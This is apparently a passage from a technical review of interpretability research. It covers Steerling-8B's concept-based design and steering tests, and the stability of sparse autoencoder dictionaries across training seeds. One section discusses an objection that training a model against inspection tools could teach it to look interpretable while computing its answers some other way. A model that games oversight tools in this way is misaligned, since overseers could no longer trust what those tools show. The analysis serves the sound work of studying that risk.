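Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computation, averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%. This shows that a model with this design can be reasonably capable. But because the other models also differ in their data and training, we can't tell from this comparison how much the concepts lower performance at this size.

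The company also fitted scaling curves to four measures of interpretability and used the curves to predict Steerling's results. Training Steerling took about 250 times the largest amount of computation covered by the fits.

| Measure | Predicted | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Error in detecting labelled concepts (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Dependence between labelled and discovered parts (lower is better) | 2.19 | 1.55 |
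| Share of output scores from concepts (higher is better) | 0.919 | 0.876 |
| Match between a concept's name and the words it promotes, out of 5 (higher is better) | 3.87 | 3.77 |

All four measures improved with computation in the small models. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) finds that detection and separation depended mainly on the number of weights, while the match with names depended mainly on the amount of training text. A fit that treated weights and text separately explained 62% to 94% of the variation between models, while a fit to total computation explained 49% to 75%. Some of that gain is automatic, because the separate fit has two extra parameters.

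These trends are weaker evidence of interpretability than they may seem. The first two measures are also training losses, and minimizing the reconstruction loss tends to improve the third. A language model scored the fourth. Ismail and colleagues earlier found that concept detection stayed flat across three model sizes, but they measured only how well the estimates ranked passages with a concept above passages without it. The later measure also depends on how accurate the probabilities are, so both results could be right.

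The dependence between Steerling's labelled and discovered parts rose sharply in the last third of its main training run. Guide Labs blames a training schedule that hid too many words and relied increasingly on the model's own concept estimates. The second stage, which changed both the schedule and the independence loss, reduced the dependence by 19%.

### Could the labels be only for show?

A short forum post about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training a model's units to match labels could make it look interpretable without the concepts having any causal effect on its decisions. The post calls such training "The Most Forbidden Technique", a name for training a model against the tools people use to inspect it. The model could learn to produce the results the tool checks for while computing its answers in some other way.

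The post offers no test, but Steerling's design gives some reason for concern. The residual is defined as $h$ minus the concepts, so the three parts always add up to exactly $h$, even if the concept vectors are random. In normal use, the output layer therefore receives the same vector as it would without any concept units. Barbiero (2026), in *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures*, likewise concludes from a diagram of the design that Steerling "is a residual model".

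Ismail and colleagues described a design with no residual, so all information had to pass through the concepts. Guide Labs tried removing the residual when designing Steerling but kept it because the model lost too much capability without it. Instead, they removed random parts of the residual during training, which discourages the model from relying on it.

In the documentation for its code, Guide Labs describes the residual as a "small correction term". By the company's measure, it accounts for about 12% of the output scores:

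$$\text{share from concepts} = \frac{|\text{labelled}| + |\text{discovered}|}{|\text{labelled}| + |\text{discovered}| + |\text{residual}|} = 0.876$$

This measure ignores signs, so it can understate the residual's importance. Suppose the labelled concepts add 4 to a word's score, the discovered concepts subtract 3 and the residual adds 1. The share from concepts is 7/8, but the final score is only 2, and half of it comes from the residual. The measure also counts labelled and discovered concepts together, so it doesn't show how much of the output depends on the labelled ones.

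### What happened when Guide Labs turned concepts up

Guide Labs tested 72 randomly chosen concepts by adding each one's vector to the model's activity at several layers while the model wrote. A language model then gave the text two scores from 0 to 2, one for how strongly it expressed the concept and one for quality. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two averages, which is low if either one is low.

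| Condition | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| After main training, no change | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| After main training, concept described in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| After main training, vector added | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| After second stage, vector added | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Adding a concept's vector clearly changed what the model wrote. But after the main training run, about a third of the concepts never became active in the concept units, however strongly Guide Labs added their vectors. The company concluded that the model couldn't respond to such changes because its training had never included them.

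In the second stage, two new losses trained the model to respond when the training program added a concept's vector. One rewarded the model for activating the matching unit, and the other rewarded it for choosing words associated with the concept. In a shorter comparison, the combined score was 1.189 with this extra training and 1.088 without it. The final model's success therefore comes partly from training for this kind of test, which makes it weaker evidence that the labels describe how the model normally works.

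Turning down a publishing concept by subtracting its vector made words such as "Publisher" less likely, but it also made unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" more likely. Guide Labs fixed this by lowering only the scores of words that the concept promotes. The side effect shows that a concept's vector can influence words unrelated to the concept's name.

The objection is therefore too strong if it means that the concepts have no causal effect, but it is still reasonable to doubt that the labels explain the model's decisions. The transformer has already done most of its computation before the model splits $h$ into concepts, and Guide Labs doesn't claim that this earlier computation is understandable. "Risk and Danger" may help produce the words of a warning without being the reason that the model gave one. A more direct test would be to turn off a concept that is active in ordinary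 text, hold the residual fixed, and check whether only the behaviour that the label describes changes.

No independent test of Steerling's interpretability seems to have been published. Barbiero describes the architecture, and Classmethod reports on running the model. The training code is not public, but the code for running the model is, so outsiders could test changes to its concepts.

### Fixing one concept with a few labels

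Steerling needed labels for more than a trillion tokens. In *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) tried to fix the position of a single concept using very few labels. They trained small autoencoders to compress a colour into four or five numbers and then reconstruct it. Each autoencoder scales the compressed code $z$ to length 1, so only its direction matters.

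The team wanted red to lie along the first axis, $v = (1, 0, 0, 0)$. For examples labelled "red", they added a loss of $1 - z \cdot v$, which is zero when the code $z$ points in exactly that direction. Only about 83 of the 96,064 training examples had this label. The team deliberately made the labelling unreliable, so even pure red received the label just 8% of the time. Another loss spread all the codes apart. The team did not specify positions for the other colours, although in some experiments they also used about 108 labels to keep vivid colours in a plane.

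Each main experiment used 60 networks trained with different seeds, and all of them formed the intended arrangement. A few labels can therefore give separate runs a shared direction for one concept, without freezing any weights. McCann's Pythia runs, by contrast, showed no sign of shared directions.

The team then tried two ways of removing red. While the network is running, suppression subtracts the part of a code that points toward red. Weight ablation permanently sets the weights into and out of the first axis to zero. The team measured selectivity by how well a colour's similarity to red predicted the damage to its reconstruction ($R^2$).

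| Intervention | Average $R^2$ over 60 runs | Spread | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression | 0.95 | ± 0.02 | 0.99 |
| Weight ablation, with the axis reserved for red | 0.86 | ± 0.15 | 0.98 |

Suppression worked consistently, but weight ablation's results depended heavily on the seed. The paper's detailed results come from the most selective run on a shortlist of the best networks, so they don't show what a typical run would do. The team had expected damage to grow with the square of similarity to red, but used the cube for ablation after seeing that it fitted.

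The axis had to be reserved for red because, in the first version of the network, ablating it damaged cyan as much as red. The network had stored cyan, red's opposite, at the other end of the same axis, which is a form of leakage. Suppression didn't affect cyan because it acted only on codes pointing toward red. To make ablation selective, the team added losses that pushed other colours off the axis. In the best run, ablation then removed red without measurable damage to cyan or the other colours in the comparison.

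Colours are an easy case because they have only three input numbers and red has an unambiguous definition. Fraser and Wielopolski found no fixed loss strengths that worked, so they had to vary the strength of each loss by hand during training. They don't know whether anchoring many concepts would make training too difficult, or whether a transformer would route information around an anchored direction.

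### Concepts that nobody listed

Labels can be used to test only for the concepts on the list. Steerling's discovered concepts are meant to cover some of the rest. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) names each one from the words it promotes most. Some respond to British spellings, the word "you" in six languages, or broken text encoding, and the model had no labels for any of these.

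The discovered concepts were less coherent than the labelled ones. Most scored between 0.20 and 0.30 on a measure calculated from the model's own vectors, compared with 0.35 to 0.45 for labelled concepts. A language model rated the two groups about equally clear and useful, but it saw only their names and top words. Since unlabelled data alone can't determine which concepts a network learns, another training run might divide the same information differently.

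Naming concepts by their top words works best for concepts that have characteristic words. "SQL keywords" is easy to recognise this way, but the model's confidence in its own answer might not be. A concept without characteristic words could get a misleading name, be split among several units, or end up in the residual. It could also leak into a unit with an unrelated label, as cyan did. Fraser and Wielopolski found that leak because they could test the whole range of colours, but nobody has a complete list of a language model's concepts to test.

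## Do separate runs find the same concepts?

A set of concepts is identifiable if the data and the learner's assumptions together leave only one possible set, apart from trivial differences such as the order of the concepts. If the concepts aren't identifiable, runs with different random seeds may find different ones, no matter how much data they train on.

### Size and brightness, or something else

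Suppose pictures of a disc vary only in size, $z_1$, and brightness, $z_2$, each measured in standard deviations from its average. The two are independent and follow standard normal (Gaussian) distributions. Now rotate them by 45 degrees:

$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt2}$$

Both new variables also have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Their covariance is half the difference between the variances of $z_1$ and $z_2$, which is zero. Because they are jointly normal, they are therefore independent. A program that draws discs from $z$ could start from $u$ instead and produce the same pictures with the same frequencies. From the pictures alone, a learner can't tell whether the factors are size and brightness or "large and bright" and "large and dark".

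Other distributions can make the rotation detectable. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are spread evenly between −1 and 1, their values fill a square, and the rotated values fill a diamond. At the diamond's right-hand corner, $u_1$ is 1.41 and $u_2$ must be 0, so the two aren't independent. Independent component analysis, a classical method, uses this dependence to recover factors from linear mixtures, up to their order, sign and scale, provided at most one factor is normal.

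The method fails if the learner also allows non-linear mixtures. A disentangled representation gives each independent factor its own unit. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove that no method can find one for arbitrary data without further assumptions or supervision. For any two or more independent factors $z$ with a probability density, there is a function $f$ such that $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$, but changing any one factor changes every entry of $f(z)$. One can build such a function in three steps:

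1. Stretch each factor until its distribution is normal.
2. Rotate the stretched factors so that each new one mixes all the old ones.
3. Undo the stretching.

Data generated from $z$ and from $f(z)$ look the same, even in infinite amounts, so a representation that disentangles one must entangle the other.

*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that the theorem doesn't account for the structure of real data, and that some models may still arrive at the right factors. Locatello and colleagues looked for such models by training more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven data sets. The random seed and the training settings seemed to matter more than the method. According to *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study, choosing good settings seemed to require labels,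 which unsupervised methods are supposed to do without. The team also found no evidence that disentangled representations reduced the number of examples needed for later tasks.

### Assumptions that restore a single answer

Extra information about each example can make the factors identifiable. In 2020, Ilyes Khemakhem and colleagues proved this for factors that are independent given another observed variable, such as the time or a class label, if the factors' distributions vary enough with that variable. A few direct labels can also fix a concept's position, as they did for red in the colour autoencoders.

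Sparsity can identify the concepts without labels. If every input contains only one of two concepts, the network's activity lies along two axes, one for each concept. A dictionary with an item along each axis can describe each input with one item, while a dictionary rotated by 45 degrees needs two. A learning method that favors descriptions with fewer items will therefore choose the axes.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) prove a general version in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that every activity vector is an exact combination of at most $K$ items from a dictionary of $M$, that the items' directions are distinct enough for each vector to have only one such description, and that the inputs cover all combinations of $K$ items thoroughly. Under these assumptions, no other dictionary of the same kind can reproduce the activity exactly with the same $M$ and $K$, or with fewer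 than $K$ items per input. A dictionary with fewer than $M$ items must use at least $2K$ of them for some inputs.

This theorem is about the best possible dictionary, which training may not find. Sparse autoencoders only approximate a network's activity, and their designers have to guess $M$ and $K$. The training loss also has many local minima, so runs with different seeds can produce different dictionaries.

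### One network, many dictionaries

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how much the seed matters. They trained two autoencoders with 32,768 items each on the same layer of Pythia-160M. Both saw the same text in the same order and differed only in their initial weights. An autoencoder has two vectors for each item, an encoder vector that detects it and a decoder vector that the item contributes to the reconstruction. The comparison works as follows:

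1. Calculate the cosine similarity between every decoder vector in one run and every decoder vector in the other.
2. Find the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity, using a standard procedure called the Hungarian algorithm.
3. Do the same for the encoder vectors.
4. Count an item as shared if both pairings give it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

The two runs shared only 42% of their items. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more autoencoders, and about 35% of a typical run's items still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. On a layer of Llama 3 8B, two runs with about 131,000 items each shared 30%.

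Smaller dictionaries agree much better across runs. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) retrained a 15-item autoencoder five times and, in a similar test, matched 93.3% of the items on average. Peng and colleagues retrained autoencoders of three sizes on activity from a Gemini embedding model, which turns texts into vectors.

| Network | Items in the dictionary | Share matched between seeds |
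|---|---|---|
| ORZ-7B | 15 | 93.3% |
| Gemini embedding model | 512 | 91.8% |
| Gemini embedding model | 4,096 | 87.0% |
| Gemini embedding model | 32,768 | 54.5% |
| Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | 30% |

Peng and colleagues' largest dictionary used 64 items per input, while their two smaller ones used 32. Paulo and Belrose found that using more items at once lowers agreement, so dictionary size may not explain the whole drop across the rows. Longer training raised agreement.

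Although the percentage of matched items fell as dictionaries grew, the number of matches rose. In the Gemini model, it went from 470 to 17,856 as the dictionary grew from 512 items to 32,768. This fits Peng and colleagues' theory, which predicts that larger dictionaries recover a growing list of the most common concepts, while rarer ones are still not recovered consistently. They also compared dictionaries of different sizes. About 73% of the items in the Gemini dictionary with 4,096 items had a match in each of five larger ones, and items that were active more often were generally more likely to have a match. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their items, compared with at most 15% for principal components.

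*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, also concludes that frequent and clear features tend to be stable while rare ones vary. However, Paulo and Belrose found a significant number of unmatched features that were active more often than features shared by all nine runs.

Researchers disagree about which sparsity rule leads to more agreement between training runs. Paulo and Belrose found more agreement between runs for autoencoders that penalise the size of the code than for TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of items active. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, found the opposite in the settings they tested. Differences in the number of dead items, which never become active, may explain part of the conflict.

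### What counts as a match

The share of matched items also depends on how researchers count matches. Suppose two runs each learn two items in a plane. Run A's items point at 20 and −40 degrees, and run B's point at 0 and 60 degrees. A's item at 20 degrees has a similarity of 0.94 with B's item at 0 degrees and 0.77 with B's item at 60 degrees. A's item at −40 degrees has similarities of 0.77 and −0.17 with the same two items.

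| Rule for run A's items | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Compare each item with the nearest one in run B | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Pair items for the highest average, then apply the threshold | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Make as many pairs above the threshold as possible | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Count only pairs with no rival above the threshold | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

So the same four vectors can give perfect agreement or none. Under the last rule, raising the threshold increases agreement because it excludes competing matches.

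Real dictionaries seem less sensitive to the pairing rule. Paulo and Belrose got almost the same share when they compared each item with its nearest neighbour. Peng and colleagues made as many pairs as possible, and excluding pairs with rivals hardly changed their results for different collections of text. The threshold matters more. When Peng and colleagues matched items from autoencoders for two embedding models by the correlation of their activity, they found about 11,000 matches at a threshold of 0.7 and 27,000 at 0.5. Shi and colleagues make a similar argument about whole networks, that two models can pass one test of agreement and fail a stricter one.

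The 54.5% for the Gemini model and the 42% for Pythia-160M are not directly comparable, even though both dictionaries have 32,768 items, because the two studies defined a match differently. Peng and colleagues required only the decoder vectors to match, while Paulo and Belrose required an item's decoder and encoder vectors to both match those of the same item in the other dictionary.

Neither test compares the codes, which describe how each autoencoder uses its dictionary items. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls an autoencoder identifiable only if separate runs on infinite data are guaranteed to give approximately the same dictionary and the same codes. It notes that the codes often vary even where the dictionaries are fairly stable.

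### The same space with different axes

Items without a match may still have something in common. Suppose one run learns four items along the axes of a four-dimensional space, and another learns these four:

$$\tfrac12(1,1,1,1), \quad \tfrac12(1,1,-1,-1), \quad \tfrac12(1,-1,1,-1), \quad \tfrac12(1,-1,-1,1)$$

Every similarity between the two sets is 0.5 or −0.5, so no item has a match at a threshold of 0.7. But both sets span the same four dimensions.

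*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) finds this pattern in real autoencoders. Individual unstable features rarely reappeared with another seed, but together they spanned nearly the same low-dimensional space in each run. The paper concludes that the seed mainly affects how a run mixes directions within a shared space.

Both autoencoders describe the same network, whereas the Pythia rotations were between separately trained models. The network's directions are fixed, and the autoencoders differ in the axes they use to describe them. A shared space is useful for some purposes, such as removing everything in it from the network's activity. But a researcher can't tell from the space alone which concepts it contains, because any set of axes would describe it.

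It is also easier for separate runs to find the same space than the same concepts. If a network's activity varies mostly within a few dimensions, almost any method that reconstructs that activity well will find those dimensions.

### Runs that start together

Ahtesham and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Atoms*, report agreement on both the space and many of its axes. They edited sentences to change either the meaning or only the wording. For each of seven language models, they learned 256 directions, called atoms, that could reconstruct how the model's activity changed when the meaning changed, but that responded little when only the wording did. Each reconstruction could use at most 32 atoms.

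They trained five runs per model and matched the atoms between runs, ignoring their signs. Matched atoms had an average similarity of 0.66 to 0.77, depending on the model, and the spaces had a similarity of 0.81 to 0.89. Between 24% and 47% of atoms had a match with a similarity above 0.9.

However, all five runs started from the same directions, the principal components of the training data. The final atoms had a similarity of only about 0.3 with these directions, so the runs moved far from their starting point and still ended near each other. But the shared start may have caused them to move in similar ways. Without runs from different starting directions, we can't tell how much of the agreement comes from the language model and how much from the shared start. Ahtesham and Zhong acknowledge this and don't claim that the atoms are strictly identifiable.

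Researchers can easily overlook a shared seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every autoencoder in its public Gemma Scope collection started from the same one. They think this probably explains why other researchers had matched items between neighbouring layers.

### Do constraints bring the runs together?

An extra constraint on the dictionary might make separate runs agree. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, require each item to be close to a weighted average of real activity vectors. They first use k-means clustering to summarise the data as a set of cluster centres, the rows of $C$. The dictionary is then

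$$D = WC + \Lambda$$

where each row of $W$ contains non-negative weights that add up to one, and $\Lambda$ allows small departures from the averages. An ordinary autoencoder can place an item anywhere, including in directions where the network has no activity.

For the image network DINOv2, the average similarity between matched items rose from 0.54 with an ordinary TopK autoencoder to 0.93 with the constraint. The drawback seemed negligible, since the share of variance explained fell only from 89.5% to 89.3%.

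Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, trace this stability to the runs' shared starting point. Every archetypal run used the same cluster centres and began with $W$ as the identity matrix, so the runs had identical dictionaries before training, while the ordinary autoencoders started from different random dictionaries. Brzozowski and Chung also started ordinary autoencoders from the same cluster centres, without the constraint. The distances below are one minus the average similarity of matched items, so lower values mean closer agreement.

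| Autoencoder | Distance, DINOv2 | Variance explained, DINOv2 | Distance, Pythia-160M | Variance explained, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random start | 0.433 | 57.3% | 0.200 | 93.7% |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 54.2% | 0.170 | 75.8% |
| Ordinary, shared start | 0.068 | 57.0% | 0.112 | 91.4% |

The shared start alone produced closer agreement and better reconstruction than the constraint did. In Pythia-160M, the archetypal autoencoder explained 18 percentage points less of the variance than an ordinary one.

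Brzozowski and Chung distinguish stability, where runs agree at the end of training, from stabilisation, where runs start apart and converge. To test for stabilisation, they trained archetypal autoencoders from different random starts and measured how far each item was from its nearest counterpart in the other run. After 50 million tokens, the average distance had fallen from 0.88 to 0.35. For ordinary autoencoders it fell to 0.17, so the archetypal constraint slowed convergence.

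Fel and colleagues tested only one group of settings, one layer of a language model and, for DINOv2, photographs of rabbits, so the constraint might help in cases they didn't test. Another constraint looks more promising, because Brzozowski and Chung report that tying each item's encoder vector to its decoder vector, so that their inner product is always one, improved both reconstruction and agreement between seeds.

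### Stable, interpretable and true to the network

An item can be easy to interpret even if it appears in only one run. One of Paulo and Belrose's items responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model could predict where it would be active with a score of 0.87 out of 1. Its partner in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. On average, items that appeared in more runs were easier to interpret, but many that appeared in only one run also scored well, so a single run misses some concepts that people would recognise.

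A stable dictionary can leave out much of what the network represents. Fel and colleagues tested an older method, convex non-negative matrix factorisation, on DINOv2. The dictionaries from different runs had an average similarity of 0.93 but explained only 55% of the variance. One type of sparse autoencoder explained 90%, with a similarity of 0.54.

The archetypal constraint may improve a dictionary in other ways even if it doesn't make separate runs find the same concepts. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects and checked whether a single dictionary item could detect each kind of object. For DINOv2, the average accuracy was 94% with the constraint and 81% with an ordinary TopK autoencoder. K-means clustering alone reached 77%, so the cluster centres can't explain the improvement by themselves.

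A dictionary can reconstruct a network's activity well without being faithful to the network, so Ahtesham and Zhong tested their atoms more directly. They took a sentence with a changed meaning, removed the active atoms from the model's activity, and measured how far the model's predictions moved back toward those for the original sentence. Removing the atoms typically closed 7% of the gap in GLM-4 and 29% in a DeepSeek model. Yet the atoms were about equally repeatable in the two models, with average similarities of 0.72 and 0.70.

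Agreement between runs can still be evidence about the network. Song and colleagues found that, on artificial data with known concepts, autoencoders that agreed more with each other recovered the true concepts better. They conclude that autoencoders that agree little are unlikely to be converging on a well-defined, true set of concepts. But they built their data from such a set, and a real network may not have one. Paulo and Belrose think it is better to treat a dictionary as one useful way of dividing up a network's activity than as a list of the features the network really uses.
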